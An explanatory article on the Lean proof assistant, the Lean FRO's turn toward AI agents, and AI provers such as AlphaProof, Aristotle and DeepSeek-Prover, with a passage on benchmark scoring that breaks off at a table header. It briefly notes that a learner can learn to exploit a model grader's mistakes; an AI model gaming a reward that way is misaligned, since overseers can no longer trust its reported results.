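# Lean and AI theorem proving: the Lean FRO, AlphaProof, Harmonic's Aristotle and language-model provers

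## How Lean checks proofs, and how the Lean FRO has adapted it to AI

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which means that people, and now AI systems, can use it to write definitions, statements and proofs as code that a machine can check. Mathematicians use it to check difficult proofs, and engineers use it to prove that programs behave as intended. AI companies use it to train models and check their output. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and the nonprofit Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO) has led its development since 2023.

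An informal proof, the kind in journals and textbooks, is prose that leaves small steps for the reader to fill in, while a formal proof includes every step. The mathematician Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls a proof formal only if it has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that in practice it takes a computer. The number of steps also makes formal proofs long. When the Lean FRO wrote its first roadmap in 2023, a proof in Lean was often more than 20 times as long as the same proof in prose, because users had to spell out trivial steps.

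### One theorem, proved twice

Take the statement "P and Q implies Q and P", where P and Q stand for any two claims. If it is cold and raining, then it is raining and cold. The example comes from Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, and its proof fits on one line:

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. `Prop` marks P and Q as claims, `∧` means "and", and the arrow means "implies".

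Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3, for instance, has the type `Nat`, for natural numbers. The last line counts as a proof because a statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type. A proof of an implication is a function that takes a proof of one statement and returns a proof of another. The function here takes `h`, a proof of `P ∧ Q`. `And.right h` extracts a proof of `Q`, `And.left h` extracts a proof of `P`, and `And.intro` combines them into a proof of `Q ∧ P`, much as a program would swap the entries of a pair.

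An expression like this is a proof term. Lean's kernel, the small part of the system that decides whether a finished proof is valid, checks the proof by checking the term's type. If the author forgets to swap the two parts and writes `And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h)`, the term is a valid proof of `P ∧ Q`. But the statement to be proved is `Q ∧ P`, so Lean rejects the term because the types do not match.

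Long proofs are awkward to write as terms. So Lean also accepts tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. With the tactics that Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the same textbook, introduces, the proof becomes:

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact And.right h
  · exact And.left h
```

At every point Lean can display the proof state, meaning the hypotheses available and the goals still to be proved. Each tactic changes it:

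| Command | Hypotheses afterwards | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P` |
| `intro h` | `h : P ∧ Q` | `Q ∧ P` |
| `apply And.intro` | `h : P ∧ Q` | `Q` and `P`, separately |
| `exact And.right h` | `h : P ∧ Q` | `P` |
| `exact And.left h` | | none |

`intro` assumes the left side of the implication and names it. `apply And.intro` splits the goal in two, since a proof of "Q and P" needs a proof of each half. `exact` supplies an expression that fits a goal exactly. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) compares the process to a game in which the goals and hypotheses are the board and the tactics are the moves.

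Someone who cannot yet prove the last goal can write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, so people can sketch a long argument first and fill the gaps later. Lean treats each gap as an extra assumption. According to Lean's reference manual, the command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes. The list includes `sorryAx` if any part of the proof is missing, even if the gap is in another theorem that the proof relies on.

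Tactics can be elaborate programs, and anyone can write new ones. This is safe because every tactic has to produce a term, which the kernel checks regardless of how it was produced. A bug in a tactic can make a proof fail, but Lean's manual explains that it cannot make a false proof pass. Users have to trust the kernel rather than the tactics. The kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, according to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026). Because it can also have bugs, other programmers have written external checkers that recheck proofs exported from Lean.

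Nobody would prove a research theorem from pieces as small as `And.intro`. Authors import what others have already proved, mostly from Mathlib, the community's main library of mathematics formalized in Lean. In May 2026 de Moura put its size at more than 270,000 theorems and 2.2 million lines of code, the work of over 750 contributors. It has grown fast. The Lean FRO counted 1.56 million lines in June 2024, and the library passed 2 million on 28 October 2025, as van Doorn (2025), in *2 million*, told the community's chat forum. (The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied, with a wink, that over 300,000 of those were blank.)

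### Why the checker suits machine learning

In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, receives a reward for those that succeed, and changes so that similar attempts become more likely. The method depends on accurate rewards. For a proof in prose, the reward has to come from a human grader, who is slow, or from another model, which makes mistakes that the system can learn to exploit. Lean can check any number of attempts without a human grader, and it rejects a proof with even one false step, however plausible. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) applied to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, trains itself on proofs in Lean in this way.

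Lean gives no credit for a good idea in a proof that fails at the end, so a learner that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. It also doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify the correct but uninteresting statement that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

A learner also needs problems in Lean to practise on, but almost all mathematics exists only as prose. Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate informal statements or proofs into a formal language such as Lean. It turns a textbook exercise into something a prover can attempt, and an informal argument into something the kernel can check. However, the kernel cannot detect a mistranslated statement. If a model renders the sentence about P and Q as `P ∧ Q → P`, Lean will accept a valid proof of that, even though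 it is not the intended theorem.

### The organization behind Lean

De Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research, according to Lean's textbook, and for several years only one other person wrote code for it: Sebastian Ullrich, who had come to Carnegie Mellon University as a visiting master's student. According to the Simons Foundation, the nonprofit incubator Convergent Research asked the two in autumn 2021 whether they would like to turn Lean into a new kind of nonprofit. They founded the Lean FRO under Convergent Research in July 2023. De Moura is its chief architect and also works at Amazon Web Services. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) gives his title there as vice president and distinguished scientist. Ullrich is the FRO's head of engineering. By May 2026 the FRO had 20 engineers.

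A focused research organization is a nonprofit whose full-time team builds one piece of scientific infrastructure over a fixed period, usually with philanthropic money. It suits work that is too much like engineering for a university laboratory and too much of a public good for a company.

The Lean FRO has a fixed term of five years. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* describes the organization's mission as improving Lean's scalability, usability, documentation and proof automation while guiding it towards long-term self-sustainability. To that end, the FRO is to disband around mid-2028 and hand over to a permanent foundation, which will need an income. The model is the foundations that support the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system.

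The FRO's income has so far come from gifts. The organization thanked Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin in its founding announcement, Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023); the Simons gift was $5 million. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave another $5 million to the FRO and the same sum to Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* describes the FRO's half as money for natural-language features and a better interface between formal and informal mathematics. According to de Moura's slides of January 2026, that money funds a three-year programme, with a team of five engineers, for a browser version of Lean, tools for writing papers, and teaching material.

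Money from AI companies came later. Harmonic gave $300,000 in February 2026. Its model Aristotle depends on Lean to verify its answers, according to the company's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* (MSI is its abbreviation for "mathematical superintelligence"). In July 2026 Amazon's automated reasoning group made the largest single donation in the FRO's history, according to the timeline in Lean FRO's *About*. The timeline gives no amount, but it must exceed $5 million.

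### From item 18 to a user of everything

The Lean FRO's roadmap for August 2023 to July 2024 already described Lean as an ideal target language for generative AI, but "machine learning integration" was item 18 in a list of more than twenty. The FRO left the training of models to others and planned tools to support their work: programs to extract training data from Lean code, and a "gym" in which an outside system could send Lean commands and read the replies. It planned to add a common interface for tactic suggestions and autoformalization later.

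In the Lean FRO's plan for 2024–25, AI was the last of eight headings and had a "partner-first model". The FRO promised a chat assistant inside the code editor, help with an AI search engine for Lean, and datasets for the French company Mistral and other partners. The 2025–26 plan dropped the heading, and none of its eight deliverables was for AI. The FRO planned to finish the standard library, speed up the compiler and ship better automation, chiefly for verifying software and hardware. It did not plan for AI systems as a separate class of user, though it may still have been interested in them, since they benefit from a faster compiler as much as other users do.

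By the end of the year, however, the FRO had launched two projects in which AI agents write the mathematics and the code. It launched a third, a registry for verified results, in August 2026. The FRO mentions AI under five of the eight headings in its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027. It now describes AI agents as users of Lean in their own right, whose needs shape the tools, and as workers on its own libraries.

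AI agents interact with Lean through lean-beam. An agent working on a proof needs the information a person gets from the editor window, especially error messages and remaining goals, in a form that a program can request and read. The FRO calls lean-beam strategically important. It is available as a preview, and the FRO plans to stabilize it and distribute it with Lean. One open design question is how to combine it with a feature that saves Lean's partly finished work to disk and resumes from there, which would help an agent that repeatedly returns to the same large file.

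Nerodia works in the other direction, for programmers who want to call Lean from Python. It lets them write a Python module entirely in Lean and generates the code that converts data between the two languages. A year earlier, the FRO had planned only sample bindings for Python, C and Rust. The FRO now puts Python first because most AI software is written in Python, and it thinks it unrealistic to expect the people who write it to switch languages.

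Agents have also changed the work on automation. The tactic `grind`, which the FRO released in August 2025, tries to prove a goal without further guidance. De Moura describes it as a virtual whiteboard where several reasoning engines share the facts they discover, merge expressions that must be equal, and split into cases when they get stuck. An example on Lean's home page concerns integers x and y for which 11x + 13y lies between 27 and 45 and 7x − 9y is at least −10. `grind` proves in one step that 7x − 9y must then be greater than 4, which a person or a language model would otherwise have to prove at some length. The claim is false for fractions but true for integers, because no integers that meet the first condition give 7x − 9y a value from −10 to 4. The closest values are 5, when x = 2 and y = 1, and −11, when x = 1 and y = 2, which the second condition excludes.

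The Lean FRO says that AI-generated proofs are becoming a major use of `grind` and of `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about fixed-length strings of bits. It has therefore decided that error messages and documentation must work as well for agents as for people. It also wants the tactics to fail quickly and report why. Slow failures are a bigger problem for an agent than for a mathematician who tries `grind` occasionally, because the agent may call it thousands of times, and the agent has only the error message to help it choose what to try next.

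Tau Ceti is the most like Mathlib of the three AI projects. In this library of formal mathematics, mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every addition against published criteria before it is accepted. Current targets include reductive algebraic groups and partial differential equations. The kernel already checks whether each proof is valid, so the reviewers are presumably most useful for judging what it can't check, such as whether a definition matches what mathematicians mean by the term.

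One reason for a separate library is the load on Mathlib. It has 28 maintainers who can accept contributions, according to Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib*, and the queue of proposals has been growing, partly because of AI coding tools. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, discusses a proposal by Kim Morrison, of the FRO, and Johan Commelin to send AI-written contributions to a separate library. Tau Ceti, which builds on Mathlib without adding to its queue, is much like the library they propose.

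Hex divides the labour similarly but produces software, a family of libraries for computer algebra. The FRO's staff write specifications, and AI agents write both the programs and the proofs that the programs meet them. For example, the specification for a routine that factors polynomials might require that the factors multiply back to the original polynomial. The FRO rates the results as already competitive with the best unverified software. That would be notable if it holds across all the libraries, because verified programs have tended to run more slowly or take years of work to produce.

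Palomar, which Morrison launched in August 2026, is a registry of results that Lean has verified. For each result, it takes a fixed version of the source files, checks the proof, and publishes the exact statement, the libraries it depends on, and reviewers' comments. Because AI-written proofs are announced weekly, readers want one place to see exactly which statements have been proved.

In the same roadmap, the FRO says it no longer plans a year ahead because its field is "changing too quickly". It does not mention AI in that sentence, though little else in the document is changing that fast. The FRO has also decided not to invest in a debugger for now. Users have long asked for one, and in 2023 the FRO tentatively planned it for the second or third year, once a new code generator was ready. The code generator arrived in June 2025, but the FRO now argues that a debugger would matter "less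 every month" because AI agents are already very good at isolating bugs and proposing fixes. It offers no measurements to support this. The decision is a reasonable bet, since the FRO has few compiler engineers and a lot of other work for them, but it leaves people who write Lean programs without an agent worse off.

### Users, donors and helpers

AI companies use Lean, and some also support the FRO. In January 2026, de Moura listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI research group among Lean's users, along with startups such as Harmonic and Axiom. Harmonic and Amazon donate to the FRO, and Amazon also employs Lean's chief architect. AI research teams with access to unreleased models are due to help the FRO harden the kernel. De Moura stresses that no single company controls the FRO.

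User demand plainly affects what the FRO works on, but there is little evidence that donations do. The Lean FRO justifies the priority of lean-beam by reporting that "customers have told us directly" that tools for agents should come with Lean, and it justifies Nerodia and the changes to `grind` by who now uses Lean and how. Only Gerko's gift has a visible programme attached, and that programme mostly serves mathematicians and teachers. Harmonic's gift is about a seventeenth of the size, and the company announced no particular project for it. The FRO was also promising datasets to Mistral in 2024, well before AI companies began to donate. Amazon's donation is harder to judge because it came only a month before the FRO published a roadmap that focuses heavily on agents. Still, the growth in AI-written proofs would have been reason enough for that roadmap, and much of it, from the standard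 library to faster builds of Mathlib, would be familiar to a user from 2023. Balancing the needs of AI companies and other users may become harder as 2028 approaches, because the FRO has to find its successor a steady income and AI companies are the users best able to pay.

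## Provers that search step by step: AlphaProof and Aristotle

A step-by-step prover uses Lean much as a person does. It reads the proof state, proposes a tactic or a short fragment of code, lets Lean run it, and reads the new state. Most proposals don't lead to a proof, so the prover needs a search procedure to decide which state to work on next. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this method to help earn a silver-medal score on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and Harmonic's Aristotle used it to reach gold-medal level a year later.

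### Proof as a one-player game

DeepMind modelled AlphaProof on AlphaZero, its earlier program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* how they turned Lean into a game. A state is the proof state that Lean displays, and an action is a tactic, written as text. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, and the game ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards still to come. A goal that takes four more tactics has a return of −4, so shorter proofs score better.

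When a tactic splits a goal into two branches, AlphaProof counts that tactic and only the longer branch. If one branch needs 3 more tactics and the other needs 5, the return is −1 + min(−3, −5) = −6, whereas counting every tactic would give −1 − 3 − 5 = −9. This encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. With the same eight tactics, a 4–4 split would have a return of −5 and a 1–7 split a return of −8, while a sum would give −9 for any split. The drawback is that the system gains nothing by shortening the easier branch.

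The player is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Given a state, it proposes tactics and estimates the return, which amounts to guessing how many tactics the longest branch still needs. A tree search then tests the proposals. When the search reaches a new state, the network suggests six tactics and Lean tries them. The search discards the ones that fail and merges any that lead to the same state. To choose where to look next, it gives each tactic a score:

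```
score = Q + c · π^(1/τ) · √(visits to all tactics here) / (visits to this tactic + 1)
```

Q is close to 1 if the tactic seems to leave few steps. It equals 0.99 raised to one less than the estimated number of steps, so an estimate of six steps gives about 0.95. The rest of the formula favours tactics that the search has rarely tried. In this part, π is the probability that the network gives the tactic, and c sets how much exploration counts. Hubert and colleagues' supplement gives τ as 200, which almost removes differences in π, since a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.997 and a probability of 0.001 becomes 0.966. The network therefore guides the search mainly through the tactics it proposes and its estimates of difficulty.

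The search tree has two kinds of branching. If several tactics are available at a goal, only one of them has to work (OR). If a tactic splits the goal, every part needs a proof (AND). At an AND node, the search goes first to the part that looks hardest, since proving the easier parts is useless if the hardest can't be proved. Unlike a chess program, AlphaProof never has to commit to a move. It keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can go back to any state in it. The network proposes more tactics at states that the search visits often.

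### Eighty million practice problems

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, with all Lean code removed. It then learned to imitate Mathlib's human authors by training on about 300,000 steps from their proofs, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic the author used there. This second stage took only about 10 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day).

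To get beyond imitation, AlphaProof had to train on far more statements than people had formalized. DeepMind fine-tuned its language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into Lean (autoformalization), starting from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. Where an expert translation existed, the team kept a machine translation for further training only if AlphaProof could prove the two equivalent. The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, using about 100,000 TPU days.

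Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right overall, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. An unfaithful translation is still useful for training, because faithfulness matters only when someone wants to know whether the original claim is true. Suppose "every prime greater than 2 is odd" loses its condition and becomes "every prime is odd". The new statement is false but still precise, and AlphaProof can disprove it with the counterexample 2. Lean can check that disproof as reliably as it checks a proof, and the network can learn from the steps.

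During the main training, a scheduler assigns the statements to AlphaProof, half the time to prove and half the time to disprove. It prioritises statements that AlphaProof has not yet tried or solves only some of the time. It rarely repeats those that AlphaProof always proves, and it drops those that AlphaProof has disproved. Each failure on a problem raises the search budget for the next attempt by 17%, up to a cap. The network trains on the proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof finds, mixed with some of the Mathlib steps, and then guides the next searches.

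This loop took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. The final network it produced solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far longer searches.

### Training on a single problem

When even a long search fails to find a proof, AlphaProof uses test-time training, in which it trains further on that problem while trying to solve it. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. It then writes more based on the most promising ones, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network goes through the same training loop on the variants and the original problem, and stops when it has proved the original.

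On the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2024) explained why this might work so well. Independent searches waste effort because they share no information. Even within one search tree, work on a difficult subgoal in one branch doesn't help with a similar subgoal in another. Retraining shares what the system has learned, because each success changes the network that proposes tactics in every search and branch.

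To measure the effect, DeepMind's experts formalized 258 past IMO problems, all those outside geometry, as a benchmark called formal-imo. Hubert and colleagues report these results:

| Average computing per problem | All | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
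| Test-time training, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

AlphaProof solves more problems with more computing, but each gain requires a large increase. Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours takes 360 times as much computing and raises the share of problems solved by about 10 percentage points. Test-time training with 500 TPU days takes 1,000 times as much again and adds about 15 points, most of them in the first 50 days. Even with 500 TPU days per problem, the share of combinatorics problems AlphaProof solves is less than half the share of algebra problems it solves in 2 minutes. The translator's weakness in combinatorics may be part of the reason, since it would have left AlphaProof with poorer practice problems.

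The web text used in the first stage of training may have included discussions, in ordinary prose, of the old Olympiad problems in the benchmark, so a new contest was a cleaner test.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed all the settings before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated five of the six problems into Lean by hand. The sixth was a geometry problem, and Mathlib lacked much of what was needed even to state such problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved it within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version, according to Google DeepMind.

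Four of the five remaining problems required an answer as well as a proof. Problem 6, for example, required finding the smallest possible value of a constant. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, generated 500 candidate answers per problem, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. Hubert and colleagues write in their main text that AlphaProof refuted "the vast majority" of the wrong candidates, which was not true of problem 6.

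AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time training on each. Only five human contestants had solved problem 6, the hardest of the contest. AlphaProof did not solve problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the official rules and gave each one full marks. With the geometry problem, the total was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

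Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, announced the result on the Lean forum on behalf of the team. Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system could claim a silver medal if it had needed three days for a problem, since the students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours, would also have solved far more in that time. Wieser replied that a medal probably had other requirements too, such as being human and under 20. The published paper accepts that AlphaProof took far longer than the contestants, but points out that earlier systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest Olympiad problems. Buzzard's objection is a good one against the medal comparison, but it does not make the proof of problem 6 any less of an advance. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* singles out that kind of hard problem as AlphaProof's most notable achievement.

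The amount of computing required is a more lasting objection. Translation and the main training together used about 180,000 TPU days, or nearly 500 years on a single chip. The AlphaProof paper acknowledges that this is beyond the means of most academic groups, and describes the work as a first demonstration that others can make more efficient.

The third objection is that people helped by translating the problems into Lean by hand. DeepMind had consulted the judges, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal statements. DeepMind also compares the hand translation to giving contestants the problems in their own language. That comparison is too generous for problem 5, which the experts could not put into Lean on the first day. But AlphaProof did not solve problem 5, and in a side experiment DeepMind's own translation system formalized problems 1, 2 and 6. Wieser also confirmed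 on the forum that the Lean statements left the answers blank, so people did not supply them. Hand translation therefore probably made little difference to the score.

AlphaProof's proofs are strange. Floris van Doorn found that its proof of problem 2 begins by induction on the number 12, written as "(10)+2", and that all the substantial reasoning is in the base case. Unnecessary steps like this lower the total reward, but AlphaProof stops searching once it has a complete proof, so it may never look for a cleaner one. Kim Morrison thought the odd style showed that the system had learned more from playing against Lean than from human proofs.

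### What Aristotle changed

Aristotle also searches one step at a time, guided by a network that proposes actions and estimates their value. The technical report *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes several changes to the search and a second system built around it.

Aristotle searches a graph instead of a tree. Simplifying the left side of an equation and then the right leaves the same goal as simplifying the right side first. A tree search would store that goal twice and might try to prove it twice. AlphaProof merges duplicates only when they come from tactics tried at the same state, but Aristotle merges equivalent states wherever they appear in the search, so a proof or failure at one applies to all of them.

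Aristotle can also try to prove the negation of any single goal it meets. A tactic can turn a true goal into a false one, for instance by discarding a hypothesis that the proof needs, and a prover could then search for a proof indefinitely. If Aristotle proves the negation, it can abandon that branch. AlphaProof could disprove statements too, but in training its scheduler chose between proof and disproof before each attempt. Outside contests, Harmonic ran Aristotle on chapters of Terence Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook, where it found four exercises that were false as written and gave counterexamples.

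Another change is that Aristotle reasons in ordinary language during the search. Before each action, the model writes a hidden chain of thought, whose length depends on the goal. It also writes comments in its Lean code, which remain visible later in the proof, when the hidden reasoning is gone. Harmonic had to force the model to write comments early in training, but later it wrote them everywhere on its own. The team takes this as confirmation that the comments help, which is plausible, though the habit may also have survived training because it did no harm.

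The larger addition is a loop around the search that works with lemmas:

1. A language model drafts an informal proof of the theorem.
2. It reorganizes the draft into a series of lemmas with very short proofs.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects any that Lean rejects.
4. The search tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem.
5. If the theorem is still unproved, the model sees which lemmas succeeded, keeps those, and writes new ones.

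Aristotle can produce a correct formal proof even when its informal draft contains a mistake. In its draft for problem 4 of the 2025 Olympiad, it confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease only at some point. Lean would not have accepted that step, but Aristotle corrected the mistake while formalizing the proof and kept the main idea.

Aristotle also uses the lemmas for test-time training. It retrains on its own attempts at the problem and the lemmas, then tries again, whereas AlphaProof trains on invented variants of the problem. A technique discovered while proving a lemma from one draft can help with lemmas from another. The Harmonic Team reports that, before the Olympiad, this retraining allowed Aristotle to solve hard problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget, but gives no figures for the improvement.

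### The 2025 Olympiad

Aristotle solved five of the six problems in 2025, enough for a gold medal. It proved four in Lean with the search and the lemma loop, and the other, a geometry problem, with a separate Harmonic solver that works outside Lean. Aristotle failed on problem 6, as did the other AI systems that reached gold-medal level that year. These included systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

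As in 2024, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, but Aristotle formalized its own lemmas. Harmonic ran the search with a model of more than 200 billion parameters, over 60 times the size of AlphaProof's. It also ran many copies of the lemma loop in parallel and let individual copies revise their lemmas several times.

Meiburg (2025) posted the proofs on the Lean forum, in *Harmonic*, where Joseph Myers, one of AlphaProof's judges, asked whether the prover had received the answers along with the problems. It had received answers proposed by another AI system. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, said that this system had passed on none of its reasoning, and declined to describe it further. The technical report adds only that the system was a language model with access to basic mathematical programming tools.

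The proofs of problems 3 and 4 also depended on more than Lean's kernel. They used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and trusts the result, so a reader has to trust Lean's compiler too. Myers argued that such a proof needs human review and should not count as formally verified. Kim Morrison reviewed the uses of the tactic and thought them correct; one only checks that 8 is divisible by 2 exactly three times. Achim replied that Harmonic could switch the tactic off with little loss of performance. The mathematics seems sound, but Myers is right that these files did not meet the usual standard for a formal proof.

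The mathematician Emily Riehl asked in the same thread how long the run had taken, and nobody from Harmonic answered. Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* later advertised the technical report as "an unprecedented view into Aristotle", but the company's account still omits the running time, the number of parallel copies and the total computing power. By contrast, ByteDance Seed (2025), whose Seed Prover also works in Lean, reported an officially certified score of 30 points after three days, and proofs of the first five problems after a longer search. Without such figures for Aristotle, outsiders cannot tell how much of its improvement on AlphaProof came from better methods rather than a larger model and more computing power.

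Harmonic now sells Aristotle mainly as a tool for proving that software is correct. According to Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, it still searches for proofs one step at a time and tries another approach when Lean rejects a step. Other systems now do better than Aristotle at translating advanced theorems and their proofs into Lean. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) tested 39 systems on this task. The AIProver system, which is built on an open-weight language model, got 36.7% right within four attempts and beat Aristotle. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 41.9% without special help and 79.8% when it could use AIProver as a tool.

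## Language models that write whole Lean proofs, and how they are measured

AlphaProof and Aristotle need a new proof state from Lean after every step. A whole-proof prover is simpler. A language model reads the theorem and writes a complete proof, which Lean accepts or rejects. One wrong line makes the whole attempt fail, but each attempt takes little compute, so the model can make thousands and Lean can check which ones succeed.

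### The DeepSeek-Prover line

The Chinese company DeepSeek developed this method over three models. The first, *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), learned from a large body of synthetic data and wrote each proof in a single pass. The models rely on expert iteration, in which a model attempts many problems, is retrained with the proofs that Lean accepts, and then tries the problems that are left. Three months later, *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) added reinforcement learning from Lean's feedback and a tree search that rewards the model for exploring new proof paths.

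The third model, V2, came out in April 2025. At that time a general-purpose model could plan a proof in prose but struggled to write the whole of it in correct Lean. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, therefore used such a model, DeepSeek-V3, only for the plan. Suppose the theorem is that two real numbers with sum 2 have a product of at most 1. A plan in Lean could look like this:

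```lean
theorem product_le_one (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := by sorry
  have h2 : (a - b)^2 = 4 - 4 * (a * b) := by sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` states an intermediate claim, or subgoal, and `sorry` stands in for its proof. The last line, a tactic for linear arithmetic, derives the theorem from the two claims. DeepSeek turned plans like this into training data, and then into a prover, in five steps:

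1. DeepSeek-V3 reasons about the theorem in prose and writes the sketch with its `sorry` placeholders.
2. A small prover with 7 billion parameters attempts each subgoal as a separate theorem. It may assume the earlier subgoals, so it can use `h1` when it proves `h2`.
3. If the small prover fills every gap, the pieces make a complete proof. DeepSeek joins this to V3's prose reasoning. It keeps only theorems that the small prover could not prove in one go, which leaves a few hundred examples.
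4. A model with 671 billion parameters trains on these examples and on plain Lean proofs from expert iteration.
5. Reinforcement learning follows. In each round the model writes 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof earns 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not, and the model shifts towards the proofs that did better than the others in their group of 32.

The model learns nothing from a problem if all 32 proof attempts fail or all succeed, so the team chose problems that were hard but solvable for the model. Early in this stage, the finished proofs often didn't follow the preceding plan. The team added a penalty for leaving out planned lemmas, and accuracy rose, especially on theorems that need many steps.

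Because the subgoals are easier than the theorem itself, DeepSeek also added them to the practice problems, as AlphaProof does with its invented variants.

### What a score at k tries means

Whole-proof provers report their results as pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves in at least one of k tries. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is 1 − 0.99^k, which is about 28% for 32 tries and nearly 100% for 8,192. On the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of contest and school problems, V2 scored 61.9% with one try, 82.4% with 32 and 88.9% with 8,192.

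Counting the best of many tries is fair for Lean proofs, though it would not be for prose, because Lean identifies the successful proof and nobody has to read the failures. But scores at different k are not comparable. Kimina-Prover Preview, a rival model, reached 80.7% with 8,192 tries. That is well above V2's 61.9% with one try, but V2 beats it with only 32.

Even results with the same k can take different amounts of work. V2 can write its proofs with or without prose reasoning first, and the reasoning makes its output about nine times as long on average. Even so, 32 tries with reasoning solve more problems than 1,024 tries without it, and they produce less than a third as much text.

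By 2026, the amount of work counted as one "attempt" varied widely between systems. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) point out in *h1* that one attempt by Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one by AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work. Papers report both as pass@1. One successful attempt by h1, the system Moalla and colleagues built at Meta, ran for 95 hours. They recommend comparing systems by what they spend per problem, which is more informative but still leaves out the cost of training.

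### How miniF2F filled up

MiniF2F has 488 problems, half for validation and half for testing. The test half is easier than its reputation suggests, because only 20 of its 244 problems come from the IMO. Another 60 come from two American school contests, and 130 are algebra and number theory exercises from a collection called MATH. V2 solved 128 of those 130 exercises but only 10 of the 20 IMO problems, so the exercises account for most of its 88.9% score.

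Some of the statements were also wrong. Harmonic's *One month in* reports that several theorems became trivial or impossible when people first encoded them. Trivial statements inflate every prover's score, and a single impossible one rules out a perfect score. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, repaired about 15 more errors. One was in a 1962 Olympiad problem that asks for all real numbers satisfying an inequality. The Lean version required a proof that every solution lies in a certain range, but not that every number in the range is a solution.

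These repairs made miniF2F a better test but left several versions in use. DeepSeek used the Kimina team's revision with a few of its own changes, and AlphaProof used another. Harmonic also divided the problems again and kept only 48 for testing. Its score of 90% was a record at the time, but each problem in that set is worth about two percentage points.

The best published score on the miniF2F benchmark was 41% in 2022. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 raised it to 63.5% in August 2024, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to 88.9% the following spring, and AlphaProof to 99.6%, or all but one problem. Moalla and colleagues left miniF2F out of their 2026 tests because current models solve nearly all of its problems.

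### PutnamBench and the answer in the statement

PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, and it separated the systems of 2025 far better. V2 solved 49 of 658 problems with 1,024 tries each. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on a held-out set, the problems from even-numbered years since 1990, and counted how many of these DeepSeek's published proofs covered:

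| System | Computing per problem | miniF2F test half | PutnamBench, held-out years |
|---|---|---|---|
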